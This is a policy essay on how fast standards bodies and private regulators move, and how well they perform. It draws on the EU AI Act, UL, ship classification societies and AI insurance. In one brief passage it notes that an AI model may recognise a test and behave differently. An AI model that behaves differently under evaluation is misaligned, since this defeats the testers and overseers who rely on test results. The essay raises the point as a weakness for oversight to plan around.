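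The legislators took only about eight months to pass the postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025, though postponing a duty is much easier than writing one.

Some of the delay arose because the Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee began drafting while legislators were still changing the text. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, also blames the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work.

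CEN and CENELEC think critics exaggerate their slowness. When a European standard was said to take eight years on average in a European Parliament discussion in March 2026, they replied in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) that the Commission's figure was 6.1 years.

CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* breaks down that average by stage. The Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request. Drafting takes 3.1 years, or 4.4 if the standard builds on international work, and submission and citation take another 1.2. Standards that do not serve an EU law take 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft, and CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference mainly to the Commission's checks. They have an interest in that explanation. Standards with legal effect are probably also harder to agree on, because more depends on them.

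Still, the figures help the case for regulatory markets. Part of the delay comes from a public authority checking every private rule before companies can rely on it. A licensed private regulator could change its rules between government audits, which would save time as long as officials resisted inspecting the rules one by one.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a faster system for developing standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to cut the average time from six years to four, partly by setting clearer deadlines and letting companies rely on interim documents. Even four years is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the proposal. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications". KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*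 explains that these are rules the Commission can adopt itself if standards bodies deliver unsatisfactory standards or none.

### A code in nine months

For general-purpose models, the EU used a public office instead. The AI Office began work on its code of practice on 30 September 2024, with independent experts as chairs and nearly a thousand participants, and published it on 10 July 2025. The code missed the Act's deadline by ten weeks but took little more than nine months to produce. The office started 16 months after the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems and finished 15 months before the first of those standards had legal effect.

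The drafting method explains much of this. The chairs had to listen to all participants, but the participants had no vote, so the chairs could proceed despite objections. The developers' legal duties would begin on 2 August 2025 whether or not the code was ready, which gave all sides a reason to finish. The chairs also had fewer companies to satisfy, because far fewer firms build general-purpose models than sell high-risk systems.

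The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because the law does not presume that developers who follow the code comply. This probably made the code easier to agree on. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The code is also vague in places. It asks developers of the most capable models to define their own tiers of risk and decide which they will accept. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret one commitment, which requires a developer to decide who oversees its risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. It appeared 15 months after the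 code, so a first rule that arrives quickly may need much more work before companies know what it requires.

### Geneva and Beijing

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and it reviews each one at least every five years. Its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, took roughly three years and came out in December 2023. The national delegations produced a sound checklist for managers, but Hadfield and Clark object that it contains no technical limits, so an inspector has no figure to test an AI system against.

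China had numerical thresholds within months of its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A national standards committee, TC260, circulated draft security requirements in October and issued the final version at the end of February 2024. Besides the 95 percent and 5 percent refusal thresholds, the document requires developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. A full national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

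The Chinese document also recommends that developers refresh their test questions at least once a month, so the test can change while the threshold stays fixed. Private regulators could do the same, and so could any public agency with the power to set a threshold.

TC260 includes companies and research institutes, but the state directs it and can settle disagreements. Chinese officials also knew what they wanted, because they had spent decades deciding what people may not publish. They have no comparable experience judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon. If speed depends on knowing the goal, the Chinese refusal tests are weak evidence of how fast anyone could write limits for the gravest risks of frontier models.

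### Old rules and long queues

A private standard can go many years without revision. Companies that write software for airliners normally demonstrate its safety by following DO-178, a standard written by RTCA, a private US nonprofit, and its European counterpart. RTCA issued version B in December 1992 and version C in December 2011, after more than six years of committee work. The US Federal Aviation Administration did not recognise version C until July 2013.

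That 19-year gap did less harm than one might expect. DO-178 mostly states objectives, such as how thoroughly tests must exercise the most critical code, and leaves the choice of tools to the manufacturer, so it goes out of date slowly. A set of attacks for testing a chatbot's safeguards becomes outdated much sooner because developers train against known attacks and users invent new ones. Standards for frontier AI therefore need much more frequent revision than those for aviation software, at least for the tests themselves.

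Medical device certification is a better guide to how fast private bodies decide individual cases. In the EU, most devices above the lowest risk class need approval from private certifiers called notified bodies. Governments license these bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay them. They resemble private regulators fairly closely, except that they can't write their own requirements.

For years, Europe's private certifiers of medical devices seemed faster than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because high-risk devices often reached European patients well before American ones. One reason was that European law required manufacturers to show safety and performance, while the FDA also required evidence that high-risk devices were effective. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that a company named PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a private certifier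 had approved its quality system.

From May 2021 the EU required medical device manufacturers to supply more clinical evidence and private certifiers to obtain new licences. The number of certifiers fell from more than fifty to about twenty. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates, and industry surveys put the usual wait at 13 to 18 months. Because there were too few certifiers, legislators in March 2023 gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to move older devices to the new system. A shortage of private standards forced a similar postponement of the AI Act three years later.

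The FDA, a government agency, decides most applications for medium-risk devices in about five months. Its usual route is less demanding than the European one, because a manufacturer can rely on a device's similarity to one already on sale, so comparing the two somewhat overstates the agency's speed. But European certifiers, which were private companies throughout, were fast when the law required less evidence and there were plenty of them, and slow when the law required more evidence and there were fewer of them.

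### Private bodies that own their rules

Hadfield and Clark can answer most of this evidence. CEN, CENELEC and ISO work by consensus and have no close rivals. Notified bodies compete with each other but apply requirements written by legislators and standards committees. A private regulator could change its own tests quickly, and it would lose clients if it kept them waiting. A fair test of whether private bodies move faster than governments therefore needs to examine those that write their own rules.

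The payment card industry is the best established example. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their security programmes into one standard for shops and other businesses that handle card data. A council founded by the card companies has managed it since 2006. Businesses must follow the standard under their contracts, and private assessors inspect the largest businesses. Card companies can fine a bank whose business customers break the rules, and the bank passes the fine on to those customers.

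In October 2014 Google researchers disclosed a serious flaw in SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic. In April 2015 the council issued a new version of its standard that no longer accepted SSL as strong encryption. Six months is very fast compared with CEN or a federal agency. But businesses had until June 2016 to stop using SSL, and the council later gave them two more years because many could not replace their systems in time. The final deadline came more than three and a half years after the flaw was disclosed.

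Larger revisions of the standard take longer. The council began consulting on version 4.0 in 2019 and published it in March 2022, and the last of the new requirements became compulsory in March 2025. This is hardly faster than ISO. The council had moved quickly when it needed to make one urgent technical change, but for this revision it invited thousands of businesses to comment on the whole standard.

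The card companies also have their own reason to want good security, since fraud costs the industry money and frightens customers. The card standard supports the idea that a private owner can change a rule quickly, but it has no competitor, so it isn't evidence about whether competition makes owners quick.

A newer example is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched a standard for AI agents in 2025 and revises it every quarter. It combines the standard with testing, certificates and insurance. No law requires anyone to buy these services, and the company has little track record so far, but its revision schedule is much faster than a consensus committee's.

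Private evaluators can also work quickly on a single model. METR, an American nonprofit, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and published its findings on release day. But OpenAI set that schedule, and METR cautioned that it could probably have found more capabilities with more time. METR also had no power to delay the release. A private regulator would need that power, which would give the developer a strong interest in how long each test took.

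Public testers keep up with this pace when they have access to a model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Anthropic's Mythos. These cases give no evidence that private testers judge models faster than public ones, although private regulators with more money might one day run more tests in the same time.

### The time it takes to license anyone

A regulatory market can move quickly only after a government has set it up. Under SB 813, California's agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving private verifiers. Licensing the verifiers could then add further delay. The EU published its medical device rules in May 2017 and licensed the first certifier under them in January 2019, even though the certifiers had been doing similar work for years. Private regulators for frontier AI would also have to recruit staff and develop their tests.

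Requiring companies to buy the service takes time too. In December 2021, New York City passed a law requiring employers to commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but it postponed enforcement twice and began only in July 2023. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

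The FRONTIER Act ties the duty to hire a verifier to the first licence, which avoids the European mistake of setting a deadline before anyone can meet it. But slow licensing would delay the duty, as it would have under the Commission's rejected plan.

A government that passed a full scheme in 2027 might have its first working private regulators around 2029 or 2030. That is a guess from these cases, and a determined government could move faster. A public testing body can start sooner. Britain's institute, for example, released Inspect six months after launching. But giving such a body the power to impose requirements would also take a statute.

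The delay from setting up a regulatory market is mostly a one-off. Private regulators could then revise their tests whenever they liked, so whether they are faster than governments overall depends on how long the scheme lasts and how often the tests need to change. Tests for frontier models probably need to change several times a year, which favours any body that can revise them without asking permission.

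### What makes a rule-maker fast

The cases differ most in how many parties could block the text.

| Rule | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU quality management standard for AI | A committee by consensus, national members by vote, then the Commission | Almost 41 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A committee by consensus, then national members by vote | About three years |
| EU code for general-purpose models | The chairs, after consulting nearly a thousand participants | Just over nine months |
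| China's generative AI requirements | A committee under state direction | Six and a half months from the interim rules |
| Withdrawal of SSL from the card standard | The card industry's council | Six months |

The AI Office consulted more people than most standards committees do, so what slows a process is giving each participant a say in whether the text goes forward, not the number of participants by itself. CEN and CENELEC seem to agree, because they shrank the drafting group and removed a vote when they needed to hurry. But consensus protects small companies, trade unions and others who would have little influence over a text controlled by a few experts or owners. Hadfield and Clark would protect these groups through the government's choice of goals, which works only if the goals are precise enough to limit what a private regulator may decide.

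Funding also affects speed, though its effect is harder to isolate. Experts on standards committees usually do the work alongside other jobs, and their employers pay for their time. A private regulator with paying clients could employ people to do this work full-time, as could a public agency with an adequate budget.

Private regulators can revise their rules more easily because they own them. A US agency that wants to change a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, answer comments and be ready to defend the result in court, while a private regulator only has to tell its clients. But a legislature could write the safety goal into law and let an agency update its test methods without repeating the full procedure each time. With only a few frontier developers to consult, such an agency could probably revise its tests about as fast as a private regulator. If legislators were willing to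 give that freedom to a licensed firm but not to their own officials, the private regulator would be faster because of that political choice, however good the agency's engineers were.

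## Underwriters Laboratories and ship classification societies

Making rules quickly is only useful if the rules make people safer. The best evidence on this comes from two older institutions that did much of what Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to do. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical goods in Chicago in 1894. Classification societies, which date from 1760, are private bodies that set technical rules for ships, inspect the ships and certify that they comply. Both supplied expertise that governments lacked, and governments later licensed them.

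### A laboratory for fire insurers

William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected buildings for Boston's fire insurers. He proposed that they test electrical equipment before it was sold, but they turned him down. The 1893 Chicago World's Fair had miles of new wiring in buildings made of jute and plaster. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair, but they hired Merrill to inspect the wiring and then wrote the policies. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, insurers and some electrical manufacturers afterwards backed the testing laboratory he had wanted.

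Merrill started above a fire station, in a room also used as a hayloft, with equipment that Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years* values at $350. His first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but found that it absorbed moisture and could not serve as insulation.

City governments had tried to deal with fire themselves. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 destroyed more than 17,000 buildings, and other cities had fires of similar scale. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) explains that developers and homeowners resisted the cost of safer building, and that officials lacked the staff and knowledge to assess risks that varied by building. Insurers had more reason to learn about these risks because they paid for fire damage.

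A manufacturer that wanted UL's approval sent a description of its product, and UL told it how many samples to supply. Engineers then burned, corroded, dropped or overloaded the samples. In 1916 the average test took a month. A council of outside experts with no commercial interest in the product reviewed the findings, and insurers received the favourable ones. About half of all products passed. From 1906 UL also sold labels for individual products, which required inspectors to visit the factory and check that the goods on the production line matched the sample.

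Manufacturers wanted the UL label because insurers made cover conditional on approved materials and cities copied UL's standards into their building codes. According to *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), large retailers such as J. C. Penney also wrote private standards into their purchase orders, so "voluntary" standards were often compulsory in practice. Lytton reports that the number of products with UL labels rose from 50 million in 1915 to 500 million in 1922.

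By 1917 UL relied on manufacturers' fees rather than insurers' money. This gave it a reason to be lenient, so Merrill took precautions. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, banned gifts from clients, and in larger regions rotated inspectors between routes so that they did not grow careless. Lytton also credits the engineers' professional pride and UL's fear of damaging its brand. The insurers probably mattered at least as much. They no longer funded UL, but they could still refuse to accept its label, and few manufacturers would then have paid for it.

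### How much safer UL made people

The evidence suggests that UL reduced fires, but not precisely by how much. Lytton relies on the historian Scott Gabriel Knowles, who concluded that UL led a new fire safety profession that reduced the risk from building materials and consumer goods when government had neither the expertise nor the will to do so. Lytton concedes that nobody has an objective benchmark for judging UL's standards, since even a cost-benefit analysis would rest on rough estimates. Fire brigades, water supplies and building codes improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in fire safety was due to UL.

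Cheit examined private and public standards in four areas: grain elevators, woodstoves, aviation fire safety and gas space heaters. Private standards often rested on educated guesses, but he judged most of them reasonable, and the unreasonable ones were more often too strict than too lax. He also counted more than 500 published UL standards, compared with about a dozen that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had issued since 1973, several of which courts had struck down. The comparison slightly favors UL, because Congress told the commission in 1981 to rely on voluntary standards where they were adequate. According to Brown University's summary of Cheit's book, government was better placed to survey real-world accidents and pay for research.

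UL could miss a danger that its backers did not pay for. UL acknowledges in its own history that its work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos stopped fires but killed people who inhaled it, and lung disease cost fire insurers nothing. Clients could also deceive UL. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, an American maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the firm had obtained UL listings through improper testing.

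### What happened when laboratories competed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, gave UL a privileged position in federal law. Many of its rules from the early 1970s required or implied that certain equipment needed approval from UL or from Factory Mutual, a laboratory run by factory insurers. In 1973 OSHA issued a procedure for accrediting other laboratories, but it never put it into effect, partly because of the cost. In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath* quotes OSHA's later admission that it had sponsored a testing "duopoly". MET, a Baltimore laboratory, went to court, and in December 1987 a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish a new rule.

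OSHA published that rule in the *Federal Register* (1988) in April. It removed the two names from 23 provisions and opened recognition to any laboratory that met its conditions. A laboratory needs suitable equipment and trained staff for each type of product it tests. It must inspect factories and check products in use to the extent each product requires, and it must be independent of manufacturers and of the employers who use the products. Recognition normally lasts five years. OSHA can withdraw it if the laboratory breaks the conditions, tests badly or misrepresents itself, but an accident involving an approved product is not in itself grounds for withdrawal. California's SB 813 treats its independent verification organisations in much the same way.

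OSHA estimated that the tests it required were worth $70 million to $100 million a year, and that UL received $50 million of this. Testing was such a small part of a product's cost that a large rise in fees would hardly have deterred manufacturers, so UL had little reason to keep its fees down. OSHA expected competition to make testing cheaper and quicker, though it admitted it had no figures to show a net benefit. It also expected 25 to 50 laboratories to apply. By 2019 it recognised 19, according to *30-Year Anniversary of NRTL Recognition* (2019) by Intertek, one of UL's main rivals.

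The laboratories compete mostly over testing, because they have to use recognised standards, many of them UL's. A laboratory that wants to apply a different standard must first convince OSHA that the standard is safe enough. A laboratory therefore can't attract clients by writing lenient rules, though it might still attract them by testing carelessly. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete over requirements and methods as well, and the American laboratories offer little evidence on how that would work.

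Competition changed UL. Lytton reports that rivals reduced its share of fire safety certification and that UL expanded into food, water and energy. In 2012 it moved its testing business into for-profit companies under a nonprofit parent, which continued to write standards and educate the public. The testing company, UL Solutions, listed its shares in New York in April 2024, and the nonprofit side kept control. UL Solutions now has outside shareholders who want growing profits, and it still tests products against standards that its nonprofit affiliates write. Nobody has published a good measure of whether goods became more or less safe after 1988. Shared standards, recalls and lawsuits against manufacturers would have limited any decline in safety.

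### From the insurers' register to the shipowners' surveyor

In 1760 a group of marine insurers and merchants who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to publish a register of ships. Its surveyors graded each hull with a letter and rated the equipment good, middling or bad, so that an insurer could look up a ship before covering it. The people who relied on the grades paid for them by subscription.

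Shipowners thought the grades unfair and started a register of their own in 1799. Competition nearly ruined both registers, and they merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, with insurers, merchants and shipowners sharing control. The merged society charged owners for surveys. Other societies formed during the century, including Bureau Veritas in 1828, RINA in Italy in 1861 and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) in 1862. Shipowners became the societies' main paying customers everywhere.

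A modern classification society is more like a private regulator than UL is, because it writes its own technical rules. It approves a ship's design, inspects the ship during construction, and returns at intervals to measure the thickness of the steel and order repairs. If the owner refuses, the society can withdraw the ship's class, which makes the ship very hard to insure or charter.

Ships also need certificates under international treaties on safety and pollution. The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, is responsible for these, but most flag states let classification societies do the inspections. An EU directive (European Union, 2019) distinguishes these statutory certificates, which a flag state or somebody acting for it issues under the treaties, from class certificates, which record that a ship is fit for a particular use under the society's own rules.

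Delegation let governments regulate fleets they could not have inspected themselves. Several of the largest ship registers belong to small countries with few surveyors. Richer countries delegated too. *The Privatization of Ship Safety* (Brooks, 1995) describes a Canadian proposal to hand inspections of Canadian ships to approved societies, so that officials could spend more time on foreign ships in Canadian ports. Many governments can also authorise the same society. Shipping therefore already works much like the facial-recognition example, in which Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates license overlapping sets of regulators.

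The International Association of Classification Societies has about a dozen members, which together class more than 90 percent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. They compete for shipowners' business, but in 2006 they adopted common structural rules for tankers and bulk carriers, largely so that no society could win orders by allowing thinner steel.

### The Erika and the Prestige

The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 with about 30,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil aboard. According to CMI, an international association of maritime lawyers, a Maltese company owned the ship, a firm in the Bahamas handled its business, and a third company, Panship, maintained it and obtained its certificates from RINA.

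Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion inside the ballast tanks. According to ITIC, an insurer of transport professionals, they concluded that RINA should have been able to detect it during its surveys that year. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reports that four societies had classed the Erika at different times, and that critics complained about how easy it was to "class-hop".

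According to the IOPC Funds (2019), which compensate victims of tanker spills, France's highest court of appeal upheld criminal convictions for pollution in 2012 against RINA and the oil company Total, as well as the owner's representative and the head of Panship. The courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, made up of €165.4 million for material loss, €34.1 million for moral damage and €4.3 million for harm to nature itself.

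In November 2002 another old tanker, the Prestige, which ABS had certified, sank off north-western Spain and spilled about 63,000 tons of oil. Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion, but the appeals court rejected the claim in August 2012, as gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit* (2012) reports. Judge Livingston wrote for the court that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. The following month the French court found that RINA had been reckless, so RINA lost the protection that an international treaty on oil spills could otherwise have given it. The FRONTIER Act would set victims a harder test than recklessness, because AI verifiers would be liable only for wilful misconduct.

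The oil mostly damaged people who had no dealings with the ship, its owner or its classification society. Classification began as a service to insurers of hulls and cargoes, who can ask which society classed a ship before they cover it, but a Breton oyster farmer has no such opportunity. The system is weakest when harm falls on outsiders, as nearly all of it would in a frontier AI catastrophe.

Two wrecks don't show that the whole system failed. Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s. Classification societies deserve some of the credit, along with double hulls, stricter treaties and port inspections, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

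### Whether bad ships look for lenient societies

The evidence on this is far better for shipping than for most private regulation, because governments check the societies' work. Under an agreement that European countries made in Paris in 1982, each country inspects a share of the foreign ships that call at its ports, and may detain a ship until the owner repairs it. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*, from the German shipping authority, reports 1,000 to 1,300 such inspections a year in German ports. Inspectors find something wrong with about half the ships and detain about 4 percent. The Paris group uses all its members' results to rank flag states and classification societies every year.

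Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, studied what led inspectors to detain a ship. The ship's age contributed 40 percent, the society acting for its flag state 31 percent, and the place of inspection 17 percent. Detention rates differed between countries mostly because different ships called there, not because inspectors worked differently. The 31 percent could mean that some societies are more lenient or that worse ships use certain societies. In both cases an inspector can infer something about a ship's condition from its society, which should not happen if every licence holder met the same minimum.

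Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping*, studied whether inspections lead owners to switch flags or classification societies. Port authorities use a ship's flag and society to decide which ships to inspect, so an owner might change either to avoid attention. They followed 7,500 vessels over six years of inspections, using a bivariate probit model, which estimates the chances of two yes-or-no events together, here a change of flag and a change of society. The model allows for hidden factors that make both more likely, such as an owner's general carelessness. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, and so were ships that had changed before.

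Owners shopping for leniency would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove their motive. A neglected ship may also change society because a new owner prefers another one, or because the old society expelled it. In either case, the ships that most need a strict society are the most likely to leave theirs.

The flag state's attitude also matters. In 2001 inspectors in the Paris group detained ships 1,699 times, and MarineLink reports that they held the classification society responsible in 380 cases. In 297 of these, or 78 percent, the society was acting for a flag on the group's Black List of poor performers. The committee's chairman, Alan Cubbin, thought this might show "double standards", meaning that societies worked less carefully for undemanding governments. The figure is partly circular, because detentions put flags on the Black List. But if Cubbin was right, a private regulator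 doesn't make up for an inattentive government.

### Rules against escaping repairs

The EU already licensed classification societies when the Erika sank, and RINA had met the conditions for recognition set by a 1994 directive. Legislators tightened the rules after the sinking and rewrote them in *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009).

When a ship changes society, the old society must now give the new one the ship's complete file, including overdue surveys and repairs. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has dealt with the overdue items. If a ship has lost its class, or is changing it for safety reasons, the flag state must have a chance to say whether it wants a full inspection. The regulation lets the Commission fine a society up to 5 percent of its average turnover and, for serious failures, withdraw recognition. The societies had to set up an independent body to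 check their quality systems, and the Commission must periodically assess that body's work.

A regulatory market for AI would need similar rules. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy, but when switching was easy in shipping, owners could leave a list of defects behind. A developer that changed private regulators should at least have to hand over every unresolved finding and fix the serious ones before the new regulator could approve a model. This would reduce competition somewhat, because developers would gain less from switching.

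### What made them work, and whether AI has it

UL and the classification societies had several advantages in common, and frontier AI has few of them.

| Condition | Underwriters Laboratories | Classification societies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay for failures | Fire insurers paid for most of the damage | Insurers pay for hulls and cargo, and for part of the pollution | Insurers exclude or cap many losses |
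| Losses are frequent and visible | House fires and electric shocks | Wrecks, and defects found in port | Many lesser harms, but no catastrophe to learn from |
| Testers understand the physics | Heat, current and insulation | Corrosion and the strength of steel | No comparable theory |
| Thousands of clients | 69,000 manufacturers by 2013 | Thousands of shipowners | A handful of developers |
| Customers demand the mark | Insurers, cities and shops | Insurers, charterers and ports | Some business customers, mainly for reliability |

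Both kinds of institution learned what to test for from frequent losses. UL printed reports of accidental electrocutions in its newsletter so that its engineers could learn from them, and port inspectors still find thousands of ship defects a year that have not yet caused a sinking. Developers and private evaluators also find dangerous behaviour in AI models, but they have no series of attacks or escapes to show whether their tests predict real disasters.

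The tests also measured stable physical properties. An engineer who knows how much current a wire carries can calculate how hot it will get, and a surveyor can measure how much steel is left in a ship's hull. Nobody can yet calculate from a language model's design what it will do when a determined user attacks its safeguards. AI is easier to inspect in one way, because every copy of a model is identical and a private regulator would not need factory inspectors to check later copies against the tested sample. But unlike an electrical appliance, a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

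Having thousands of clients protected the testers' independence. UL could fail half the products it saw because losing one manufacturer hardly affected its income. EU law likewise bars a recognised ship classification society from depending substantially on a single company for its revenue. A private AI regulator would find that condition hard to meet because it would have only a few frontier developers to serve.

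Some AI customers do want a certification mark. A company that buys an AI agent to handle refunds worries that the agent will pay the wrong people, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's certificate is meant for such buyers. But these buyers have no similar reason to pay extra for evidence that the underlying model won't help a stranger make a weapon. Customer demand therefore encourages certification against faults that harm customers, but mostly not against catastrophes.

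### Insurers are leaving

The absence of insurers may be the most serious gap. In the 1890s insurers paid for a laboratory in response to a frightening new technology, but in 2026 many are excluding AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this regulating "by withdrawal". It reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

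Insurers have long judged new risks by nine criteria set out by the economist Baruch Berliner. According to the assessment that CSIS uses, generative AI fails three of them outright: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and the insurer knows much less than the customer. An insurer usually can't see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, while insurers depend on covering risks that don't all go wrong together.

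A small specialist market offers AI cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, which is close to what the fire insurers did. But these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. Legal claims can already exceed these limits. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, and CSIS cites a count in which American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

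Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks insurers could still become useful overseers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he did the research before he joined. He notes that testers can attack an AI system cheaply, whereas nobody could stress-test a nuclear reactor that way. He also argues that insurers can price rare disasters when they cover them knowingly. In the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear plants expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000.

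The nuclear example is the best evidence that insurers can play this role without a long record of past accidents. But Congress had capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957 and promised public money above what private insurers would cover, so insurers never had to bear the worst case. Trout himself expects insurers to exclude AI catastrophes if left alone. Large developers could then insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would not be independent enough to restrain them. He wants developers to form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, with compulsory cover as a possible last resort.

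Cyber insurance suggests that insurance alone is not enough to make clients safer. According to CSIS, the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security, although Trout reports that insurers have lately begun scanning clients' systems continuously. Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout writes that after some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers kept investigators from sharing findings with the client, because written findings could later serve as evidence of negligence.

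### Whether a licence can fill the gaps

Defenders of regulatory markets can reply that the law would replace the market pressures that UL and the early Lloyd's Register relied on. Companies would have to hire a private regulator even if customers did not demand its mark, and a licensing authority could revoke the regulator's licence, much as insurers could stop accepting a mark. CSIS similarly wants governments to license independent verification organisations, arguing that insurers cannot price risks they cannot see and so need the verifiers to be in place first.

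The reply is convincing about demand. Flag states and ports already require certificates from shipowners who would rather not pay for them, and a law could just as easily require one from an AI developer. The reply is less convincing about the role insurers played. A fire insurer lost money when UL made a mistake, but an official who licenses a bad regulator may lose nothing for years. Officials also have many other responsibilities, and they may be slow to act against a regulator whose clients are important employers.

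Shipping supports a more modest version of the reply, in which licensing helps if government also checks the results itself. European authorities can compare societies using thousands of port inspection results. Even so, authorities have repeatedly learned from a wreck that a licensed society's work was not good enough. The strictest rules came after the Erika sank, and the sinking of the American cargo ship El Faro in 2015 exposed similar weaknesses in the US Coast Guard's reliance on ABS.

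Fires and port inspections supplied evidence about how well Underwriters Laboratories and ship classification societies did their work, but a licensing authority for frontier AI would have to create its own. It could build weaknesses into a test model, give the model to every private regulator, and count how many weaknesses each one found. This would produce comparable results without waiting for a disaster and expose a lazy regulator fairly quickly. It would be much less informative about dangers that nobody had thought to build in.

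## Whether supervising private regulators takes the expertise that government lacks

Few officials could plant weaknesses in a test model that a careless red team would miss. The rest of a licensing authority's work also takes expertise in AI, because government must judge whether a private regulator's methods work before licensing it, and can discipline it only after noticing that they have stopped working. But the scheme exists because government is short of that expertise. So either government has the expertise and could regulate developers itself, or it lacks the expertise and cannot supervise the private regulators.

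Hadfield and Clark reply that checking results is easier than designing rules. For example, an official who could not design a braking system can still count crashes. They also argue that there would be far fewer regulators to watch than companies.

Hadfield and Clark write that governments will have to "increase their own access to in-house technical expertise", and that the scheme may ease the problem of recruiting experts but not remove it. The objection is too stark in treating expertise as something a government either has or lacks, because a government might have enough specialists to supervise private regulators but too few to regulate every company. How many it needs for supervision depends mostly on whether it can observe the results.

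### Where counting is enough

Suppose two private regulators oversee self-driving cars, and each one's clients drive 50 million miles a year. If one group has one injury crash per million miles and the other has two, the authority will count about 50 crashes in the first group and 100 in the second. Chance would typically shift those totals by about 7 and 10, so a gap of 50 is very unlikely to be luck. An official can see which regulator's clients crash more often without knowing anything about the cars' software.

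The official does need some statistics, because one fleet may drive in crowded cities and the other on empty motorways. Somebody also has to check that companies report every crash. Road safety agencies already have these skills. But even on the roads, the authority could not rely on deaths alone. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet of this size with an average record would have a death about once every 20 months. Agencies learn more from less serious crashes, which happen often, and they have decades of data on how these relate to deaths.

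Fraudulent payments and rejected job applications are also common enough to be counted. Deciding whether a difference between groups of applicants is unjustified takes legal judgement, but governments have plenty of that. The reply to the objection is good in fields like these.

### Fifteen developer-years

Now suppose that five frontier developers operate under the scheme for three years without a catastrophe, which gives the authority 15 developer-years of evidence. If each developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁵. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record rules out any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent, which means any p above about 0.18.

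Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual risks above roughly one in five for each developer. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year would be far too dangerous, yet five such developers would have about a one-in-five chance of getting through three years without one. Ruling out an annual risk above one in 100 takes about 300 developer-years, or 60 years with five developers. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 would take those five developers about 600 years.

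Comparing private regulators is even harder. Suppose each client of a good regulator runs an annual risk of 0.5 percent, and each client of a bad one runs a risk of 5 percent. If each regulator oversees three developers for three years, the good one will have a clean record about 96 percent of the time and the bad one about 63 percent. A clean record is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the good regulator, although its clients run a tenth of the risk.

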